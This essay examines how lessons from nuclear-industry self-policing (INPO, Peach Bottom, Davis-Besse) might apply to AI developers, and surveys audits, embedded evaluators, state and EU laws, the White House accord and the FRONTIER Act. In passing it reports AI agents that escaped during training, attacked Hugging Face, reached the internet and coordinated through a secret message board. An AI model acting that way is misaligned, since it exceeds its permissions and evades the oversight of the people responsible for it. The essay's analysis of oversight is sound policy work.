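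Late that year the company hired six General Electric engineers to make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told management how the operators behaved, and when that had no effect, they told the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors to shut down because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run them safely, as the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains. Staff later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one time when everyone there was asleep.

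Up to this point, INPO had failed. More than two years of private warnings hadn't changed the company, and INPO had improved the plant's rating five months before the shutdown. The NRC stopped the reactors, acting on a tip from contractors.

INPO was more useful afterwards. The company blamed the operators, but in August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the trouble came from headquarters and that the recovery plan was unlikely to produce lasting change. INPO rated the plant 5 again in September. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganized. In December the company at first refused to let INPO see its interviews with staff. Pate had no legal power to demand them, but he insisted and got access.

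On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the board committee that the staff's behavior was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He added that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs, but apparently nobody at headquarters had faced any consequences. He wanted copies sent to every director, NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised no new substantive issues. Austin resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group.

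The letter worked where earlier ones hadn't because other people could read it. They included NEIL, which could reconsider the insurance; the co-owners, whose plant was making no electricity; and the NRC, which decided when the plant could restart. INPO wasn't solely responsible for the result. Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that the NRC's chairman had already given the executives what a spokesman called his strongest "tongue-lashing". Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the NRC let the plant restart in April 1989, after the company had made what its representative called radical changes.

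### The corroded lid at Davis-Besse

The water in a reactor like Davis-Besse's contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal nozzles pass through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. If a nozzle cracks, water leaks out and boils away, and the acid it leaves behind can corrode the lid.

In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle saw it tip over. Acid had eaten a hole of 20 to 30 square inches beside it, through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to do so, was holding in the reactor's high-pressure water. Nobody was hurt, but GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) calls it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

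Staff at the plant had plenty of warning. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, they found acid deposits on the lid at refuelings in 1996, 1998 and 2000 and restarted the reactor each time without evaluating them. Filters on the radiation monitors, which usually lasted a month, sometimes clogged in a day. From May 1999 the filters collected a reddish-brown material, and a laboratory found rust in it that had probably come from a small steam leak. Between late 1998 and early 2002 the company cleaned deposits off its air coolers 28 times while the reactor was running, but never traced the leak to the lid.

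Managers had meanwhile cut the engineering staff from 218 to 123 over ten years, and at least 11 times they postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. In 1998, acid had also dissolved nuts on a valve at the same plant. One of the plant's engineers presented the lessons at an industry workshop in May 2001. The last slide read "May your boric acid always be white!", since red deposits mean that steel is corroding. Staff had seen red deposits flowing from the reactor's lid in 2000.

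INPO's regular visits didn't prevent any of this. The NRC task force found that some third-party reviews had noted the leaks and the damaged valve without putting the evidence together. The company's own auditors praised the cleaning of the lid in 2000 without looking at it. The NRC regarded Davis-Besse as a "good performer" and was concentrating on worse plants. In late 2001 it drafted an order to make the company shut the reactor down and inspect the nozzles by the end of December, but then let it run until mid-February.

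Peer inspection and federal regulation therefore failed together, although one was supposed to catch what the other missed. One reason is that much of the industry and the NRC shared the mistaken belief that acid on a hot lid would dry into fairly harmless crystals, so a second inspector added little protection. Tests had shown that acid solution from a leaking nozzle could corrode about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew about them.

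INPO responded forcefully once the hole was public. In a confidential report that autumn, it warned that the cause of the hole, putting production ahead of safety, might be a wider problem in the industry. The public learned of the warning only because somebody leaked it to the New York Times, according to *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse* (Schaefer, 2002). INPO also had managers at every American nuclear station study the case, and sent teams to check what each station had done about it.

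### How much better the plants got

In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have made by running at full power all year. By 2007 the median was above 91%. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about six a year at a typical plant to none at most plants. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates fell to about a seventh of their 1980s levels.

These are INPO's figures, and INPO attributes much of the improvement to the industry's efforts, with its support. It's hard to say how much is due to INPO, because all the operators joined, so there is no group for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Companies replaced worn-out steam generators, which INPO acknowledges as a cause, and learned to run reactors longer between refuelings. Several troubled plants closed in the 1990s, which raised the industry average.

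INPO's effect is also hard to isolate at single plants. Arkansas Nuclear One went from near the bottom of INPO's scale to a 1 in about two years, according to IBEW, the electrical workers' union. But the NRC had also put the plant in one of its lowest categories, so two sets of inspectors were pushing for the same repairs. INPO probably deserves a fair amount of credit for better training and fewer emergency shutdowns, where its work was most direct, and less for the extra electricity, though nobody can put a percentage on either.

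Output is also a poor measure of safety. For most faults, safety and output go together, because a plant that keeps breaking down earns nothing while it's shut, and this made INPO's advice easy to take. At Davis-Besse they conflicted. Finding the leak would have meant longer shutdowns, so a company judged on output had a reason to leave the reactor lid dirty.

### High-reliability organizations and Perrow's objection

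A "high-reliability organization" is one that runs hazardous technology for long periods with few accidents. Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues studied how nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid achieved this. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) lists the five traits their work identified, most of which don't fit easily with how startups operate.

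| Trait | What the organization does | How a startup compares |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Studies every near miss and distrusts a quiet period | Learns from failures too, but often after release |
| Reluctance to simplify | Keeps experts who disagree and invites hostile reviews | Founders have a large say, and reviews take time |
| Sensitivity to operations | Always has a few people who know what the whole system is doing | Systems change too fast for anyone to keep up easily |
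| Commitment to resilience | Practices for surprises and improvises well | Often good at improvising, less often at practicing |
| Flexible structure | Lets anyone raise an alarm and halt work | Few layers of management, but a halt delays the next product |

Startups do better here than one might expect. They are used to surprises, and a junior engineer can often reach the chief executive, which would have been unthinkable at Philadelphia Electric. They are worst at stopping, as OpenAI showed when it let its cyber test continue after the alert of 27 June 2026.

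A weakness of the research is that it started from organizations with good records. Some of the same traits may be common in organizations that later have accidents. In 2001 the Davis-Besse plant had a good reputation, a program for controlling acid corrosion and an engineer who lectured on the subject.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have catastrophic accidents however well people manage them, because their parts affect each other in ways nobody foresaw and trouble spreads before anyone understands it. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, a light in the control room suggested that it had closed, and operators cut the flow of cooling water when the reactor needed more. Extra safety devices don't necessarily help, because they can also interact with other parts in unforeseen ways. Perrow thought the United States should give up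 nuclear power.

No American power reactor has melted down since, which counts against the strongest version of his view. Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse don't support it much either, because in both cases people saw the problem and didn't act. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds the same failure to act on known problems in many famous disasters, and blames constant rush, poor incentives, weak internal controls and cultures where bad news is unwelcome. It argues that much of the technology industry already works this way.

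Perrow's argument looks stronger for AI agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had built a way to cooperate that nobody had planned. If accidents like this are normal in Perrow's sense, good management will make them rarer but won't eliminate them, so the company has to limit the damage an agent could do when it escapes. Dietterich draws a stricter conclusion, that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization can't achieve high reliability.

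### Whether AI companies could copy INPO

When the industry founded INPO, most American utilities were regional monopolies. State regulators set their prices and generally let them recover reasonable costs from customers, so a utility that spent more on safety didn't lose business to a careless one. It also risked little by showing its plant to engineers from other companies. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers, and an inspector from a rival could learn how they train their models.

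Competition may not prevent AI developers from policing one another. Many nuclear operators have competed in electricity markets since the 1990s, and INPO survived. But AI developers can take each other's customers by releasing a better model, whereas electricity is the same whoever makes it. An AI version of INPO would therefore need permanent inspectors with no stake in any developer, and would have to rely less on staff borrowed from the companies it inspects.

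Reactor engineers also knew the danger they had to prevent, a core losing its cooling and melting. After decades of experience, INPO's teams could recognize a well-run plant, although they were still wrong about the acid. Nobody has comparable experience judging whether an AI developer is well run, and even the companies struggle to say whether a model could help experts make a novel pathogen. The models also change much faster than reactors. At Anthropic's recent pace, an inspection team visiting every two years would miss about nine versions of Mythos between visits.

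The largest gap between AI and nuclear power is that no American agency licenses AI developers or has clear authority to close one that is badly run. The Commerce Department relied on export law to get Fable 5 off the market. Philadelphia Electric could ignore INPO for years, but it had to obey the regulator's order to shut. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, but wanted self-policing only as a "supplement to government oversight", according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Bhardwaj likewise wants the state as a "background enforcer", and accepts that rivals who meet to discuss safety could form a cartel.

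It is also less clear that one AI company's failure would hurt the others, as a reactor accident would hurt other nuclear operators. The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models didn't keep investors away from Anthropic's shares in November 2026. A mass killing with an AI-designed pathogen would probably hurt the whole industry. AI developers have nothing like the liability pool that reactor operators share.

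Membership would also be a problem for an AI counterpart to INPO. Companies that run reactors are easy to find because they need a license, but a foreign AI developer can publish its model's weights without joining anything. INPO itself has trouble reaching startups. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, of INPO, says the organization hasn't had much communication with some new reactor companies, many of which are developing very small reactors.

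Even a perfect copy of INPO for AI developers would cover only part of the danger. INPO's evaluations in 2007 dealt with operations, maintenance, training and similar areas, but its list didn't include security against theft. A nuclear plant also doesn't have to worry that a customer will use its electricity to make a weapon. AI developers have to worry about both theft and misuse by customers, so peer inspection would help them more with operating competently than with preventing either.

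The exchange of incident reports is probably the easiest part to copy. If OpenAI had warned other developers when it first saw agents reach the internet in May 2026, Anthropic might have searched its own logs two months earlier. Companies could share such warnings without revealing how they train their models or having to agree on a rating scale first.

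## Audits, laws and voluntary accords for AI companies

Sharing incident reports would help AI developers learn from one another, but the public would still have to rely on the companies' own claims about safety. By December 2026, some outsiders had begun to check those claims. Evaluators from a nonprofit had desks at Anthropic. AI laws were in force in California and the European Union, and six companies had signed an accord at the White House. However, no American official had clear legal power to block the release of a dangerous model.

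### What an AI auditor would see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of frontier AI developers similar to financial audits, in which an auditor reads records that the public never sees and publishes an opinion on them. Auditors would check whether a company's claims about safety and security are true, and whether it follows its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at misuse by customers, unintended behavior by the AI, theft of model weights or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

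The auditors would need to examine the models' internals, learn how the company trains them, read records of its decisions and its use of computing power, and interview staff. The most sensitive documents could stay on the company's premises, where a few auditors would read them under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The audit would cover the whole company as well as its products, because a model can do damage before the company releases it. For example, OpenAI never meant to release one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face.

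Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much auditors must take on trust. At AI Assurance Level 1, roughly today's best practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly vouch for a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public material, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. The proposal recommends level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 soon for the leading ones.

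For now, even a good audit could fail to detect that a company was lying. The Atomic Energy Commission's accounting checks at NUMEC had the same weakness.

Audits also go out of date because models change quickly. Under the proposal, each finding would come with conditions and expire when they were no longer met. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a new review, and software would monitor for smaller changes between reviews.

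The proposal is less settled on who should pay the auditors. Companies usually pay their own, and Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on alternatives. In the meantime, they would make auditors disclose financial ties, standardize contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and developers. A nonprofit with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could take away their accreditation. They modelled this nonprofit on the accounting oversight board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal.

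Several co-authors work for organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, that would get more business from compulsory audits. These co-authors also know better than most people what companies currently withhold.

### Evaluators with desks at the companies

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which it describes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

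METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information agreed beforehand, and METR may complain publicly if it thinks the company has redacted too much. These terms are better than those outside investigators got at OpenAI in the summer, when the company could remove any non-public information.

The evaluators can't see legal advice or customers' data, and they need special approval to see the design of the models. The lack of access to customers' data matters for weapons because attempts to get help with a pathogen would appear in that data. METR can examine the filters, but it would have to rely on Anthropic to tell it who had tried to get around them.

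Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but OpenAI's own timeline supports the argument, since the first signs came from agents in training runs in May.

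Six people may be too few to assess AI risks at Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell rightly replies that banks get whole teams. A bigger difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can give the bank orders, while METR can only publish.

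OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo, on 16 November. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the agreements fall short of that promise. OpenAI says it is meeting its commitments under the White House accord. This is plausible because the accord commits it to less than Altman promised.

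Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations, even with full access, may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions. Apollo suggests that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to prove or disprove. This would at least make it harder for a company to ignore a bad result.

### When a company picks its own auditor

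Ball, who co-wrote the auditing proposal, has named METR, Apollo and Brundage's institute, AVERI, as early examples of the private verifiers he favors. Such verifiers would inspect the biggest developers and answer federal officials' questions about national security.

The main objection to private verification is that verifiers need clients. Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's accounts, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. An AI evaluator has fewer possible clients than an accounting firm, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. If it loses access to one of them after a harsh report, it loses a large part of its work.

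There is good evidence from another field that how auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true figure was well above it. For some of the factories, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied, and the factories polluted less.

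AI regulators could copy most of this by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors themselves. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy, because anyone with the right equipment can sample a chimney again, but two honest experts could disagree about whether a model would help someone make a virus.

Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing center, CAISI, points out in the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies have so far not asked for more oversight from the center. They plan instead to set the terms of their own audits and pick the evaluators. Stosz now works for Transluce, which could win some of that auditing work, so his complaint isn't obviously self-serving.

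### The rules and who enforces them

Most of the laws cover developers based on the number of calculations, or operations, used to train a model. The table compares the main rules with the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US House.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must show, and to whom | Largest penalty | Power to block a release beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties starting at $500 million of yearly revenue | Safety framework and model reports to the public; serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
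| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large developers, defined much as in California | Safety framework to the public; incidents to the state within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | None |
| EU AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce on these models since August 2026 | Suppliers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Technical documents to the Commission on request; for the most powerful models, risk assessments and incident reports too | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
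| White House accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Safety controls to an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | None | None outside the company |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 version, not law) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and spending | Model reports and redacted audits to the public; incidents to the Commerce Department | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | The Commerce Secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent |

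California's SB 53 requires companies to write down their safety rules and follow them, but a company can comply with weak rules. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The $1 million fine is also small compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. Publicity and the threat of further investigation probably worry a company more than the fine.

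Two other California bills address the lack of auditors. SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let approved private bodies certify AI developers that volunteered, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over harm. That protection would attract volunteers, but a company with a lenient certifier might be less accountable than before. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register with the state and let people report their misconduct. Neither bill, in these versions, would let the state stop a developer from releasing a model.

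New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of the RAISE Act that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's approach and leaves out the ban. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on audits than either state's law, requiring independent ones every year from 2028. The requirement is useful, but the first audits will come more than a year after OpenAI rated a model Critical in cybersecurity.

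The EU has the strongest powers of any of these authorities. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a supplier to restrict or withdraw it. A fine of 3% of Anthropic's recent annualized revenue of $68 billion would be about $2 billion. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also signed an EU code of practice that commits them to reporting on their most powerful models and, in most cases, using independent evaluators. But these duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, so they may not cover a research model that stays in the laboratory, like one of those that attacked Hugging Face.

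The Trump administration has tried to weaken the state laws. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them and cut some broadband funding for states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one in May 2026, before a court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but the threat of a lawsuit may have some effect.

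### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed what Trump called a "morally binding" agreement. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of oversight. Each company promises to monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure any problems are fixed.

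This design makes sense for a company that wants to find its own faults. OpenAI's July failures involved patchy monitoring and confusion over who could stop a run, and a team assigned to check for such problems might have noticed them. But the accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The six companies could therefore hire different auditors who measure different things.

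On 3 December, the government and the companies set dates for some of the commitments. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but they will have more trouble learning what the auditor found, because the quoted text provides for reports to the board and not to the public.

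*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported in August that only selected companies would see how officials judge new models in the government's voluntary review before release. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined others in asking Trump to publish the framework. Some test questions should stay secret because a developer could train a model to pass them, but that doesn't justify hiding the whole procedure. Without seeing it, people can't tell whether officials apply it equally to a friendly company and a critic.

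### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. Developers in the lowest tier would only have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the next tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending on AI development, measured over three years. These companies would also have to hire an auditor each year to check that they follow their own safety framework.

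A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough. This would correct the main weakness of California's law. The Foundation for American Innovation, where Ball was a senior fellow, likes the bill because it doesn't write into law technical standards that would soon be out of date.

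The verifier's standard is looser than it sounds, though, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that would bring $100 billion of benefits but has a 1% chance of contributing to a $5 trillion disaster would pass, since the expected loss is $50 billion. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, particularly if the benefits went mostly to others.

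If a verifier decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to another 90, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to continue the suspension. The Secretary would have to state the reasons in the order and justify it at a quick hearing. Anthropic received neither a statement of reasons nor such a hearing when the government used export controls against its models in June.

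Under the bill, a startup could raise $5 billion, spend it all on training, and stay in the lowest tier because it had no revenue. It would need no auditor or verifier, even though it would have few established procedures and a strong need to impress investors. The department could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. A smaller biology model could also fall below 10²⁶ operations and not be covered at all.

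The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan's 19 November rewrite would leave stricter state laws in place. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

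Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group CCIA, argues that differing state rules cost small businesses the most (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a fair point about AI law in general, but the frontier laws of California and New York put their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to comply with several states' rules.

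Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and AI regulation has some Republican support. But the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain, and Trump dislikes anything that might slow the industry.

### Licences before training or release

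A licence would require the developer to show beforehand that a model is safe enough, whereas an emergency order requires the government to show that it is dangerous. An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, calls for a federal licence with independent testing before release and a power to pause training regardless of any computing contract. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

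The strongest reason to doubt licensing is that officials could abuse it. Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to ruin Anthropic's business over two contract terms, and an official who controlled its licence could have done so more easily. The essay acknowledges this danger and says no administration should use licensing to get favors, such as unrestricted military use. Published criteria, fixed deadlines and court appeals would help. An agency whose leaders the president couldn't dismiss at will would help more, if the courts allowed it.

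Licensing might also protect the big companies. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that these companies are using safety to build "a wall or a moat". A high threshold for licensing would spare most small firms, but it should depend on a model's abilities and training cost, not on revenue.

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model could help experts make a novel pathogen, so a licensing agency would sometimes have to guess. Anthropic already guesses, with revenue at stake, and licensing would at least move the decision to an agency without that conflict of interest. Licensing is probably worth the delay for a model near the CB-2 or Critical level, but probably not for ordinary models.

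### Security standards and staff vetting

Legislators could require every frontier developer to meet a given level on RAND's security scale and to check the background of anyone who can copy its model weights. With a common standard, developers would not have to fear losing staff to a less strict competitor. The FRONTIER Act only requires large developers to cover the security of their weights in their frameworks, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department would write later.

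Most researchers don't need to be able to copy a complete set of weights, so a company could give that ability to a few dozen people, vet them closely and leave everyone else alone. This would reduce the risk that vetting drives out the foreign researchers the laboratories depend on, which is the best objection to it. The 2002 rules for dangerous pathogens work in a similar way. Background checks alone wouldn't have stopped Bruce Ivins, if the FBI was right about him, so a standard should also require two people to approve any copy.

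### Insurance and strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Two bills in Congress would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. Insurers could also charge careless developers more, as the nuclear operators' shared insurer does with careless operators.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. A one-in-10,000 chance of a pandemic that costs $5 trillion is an expected harm of $500 million. A developer worth $1.5 trillion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $150 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $300 million on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the public would gain from it.

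Compulsory insurance would close part of the gap, but private insurers might refuse to cover trillions of dollars in losses, as they refused to cover the worst reactor accidents before the Price-Anderson Act. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and another co-author of the auditing proposal, has suggested that courts award extra damages for small incidents that could have become catastrophes. A company would then pay for the risk it took at Hugging Face as well as for the repairs. Juries might be bad at estimating the size of a disaster that never happened, but the company now pays almost nothing for that risk.

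As a smaller step, Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies, and require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover for those risks. This would show how insurers price the risk.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Peach Bottom's reactors shut down because contractors told the regulator about sleeping operators. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger, but only if their job is to assess or manage such risks. California's general whistleblower law covers other employees, but mainly when they report lawbreaking. An engineer who happened to notice agents using a secret message board might not know whether either law applied.

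A Utah legislator, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce a bill that would protect employees who disclose problems, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and is about to enter Congress, wants federal protection for them. Companies can reasonably object that an employee might leak trade secrets or, worse, the details of a dangerous experiment. Legislators could address this by protecting reports to a government office whose staff have security clearances, but not necessarily reports to the press. Protecting these employees is the cheapest of the proposals and doesn't require agreement about how dangerous the models are, but it does require an office that will act on the reports.

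### Postponing share listings

The Common Dreams essay, published before Anthropic's listing, asked Congress to postpone the Anthropic and OpenAI listings until a licensing law was in place. It argues that once pension funds own the shares, millions of savers will have a reason to oppose any slowdown. Anthropic's computing contracts add to the pressure against a slowdown, since about 80% of the commitments in the draft prospectus were reportedly non-cancellable. The Securities and Exchange Commission can delay an offering but can't block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous, so Congress would have had to act.

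Congress let the listing go ahead, and it has produced some of the best public evidence about the company. Without a prospectus, outsiders might never have learned how much revenue came from customers who broke the company's rules, or that the company had met its own threshold for automated AI research. One objection to delaying listings is that a company kept off the stock market could keep raising private money while disclosing much less. Congress could answer this objection by requiring the same disclosures from every frontier developer, listed or not. That would be worth doing even if Congress never delayed a share sale.
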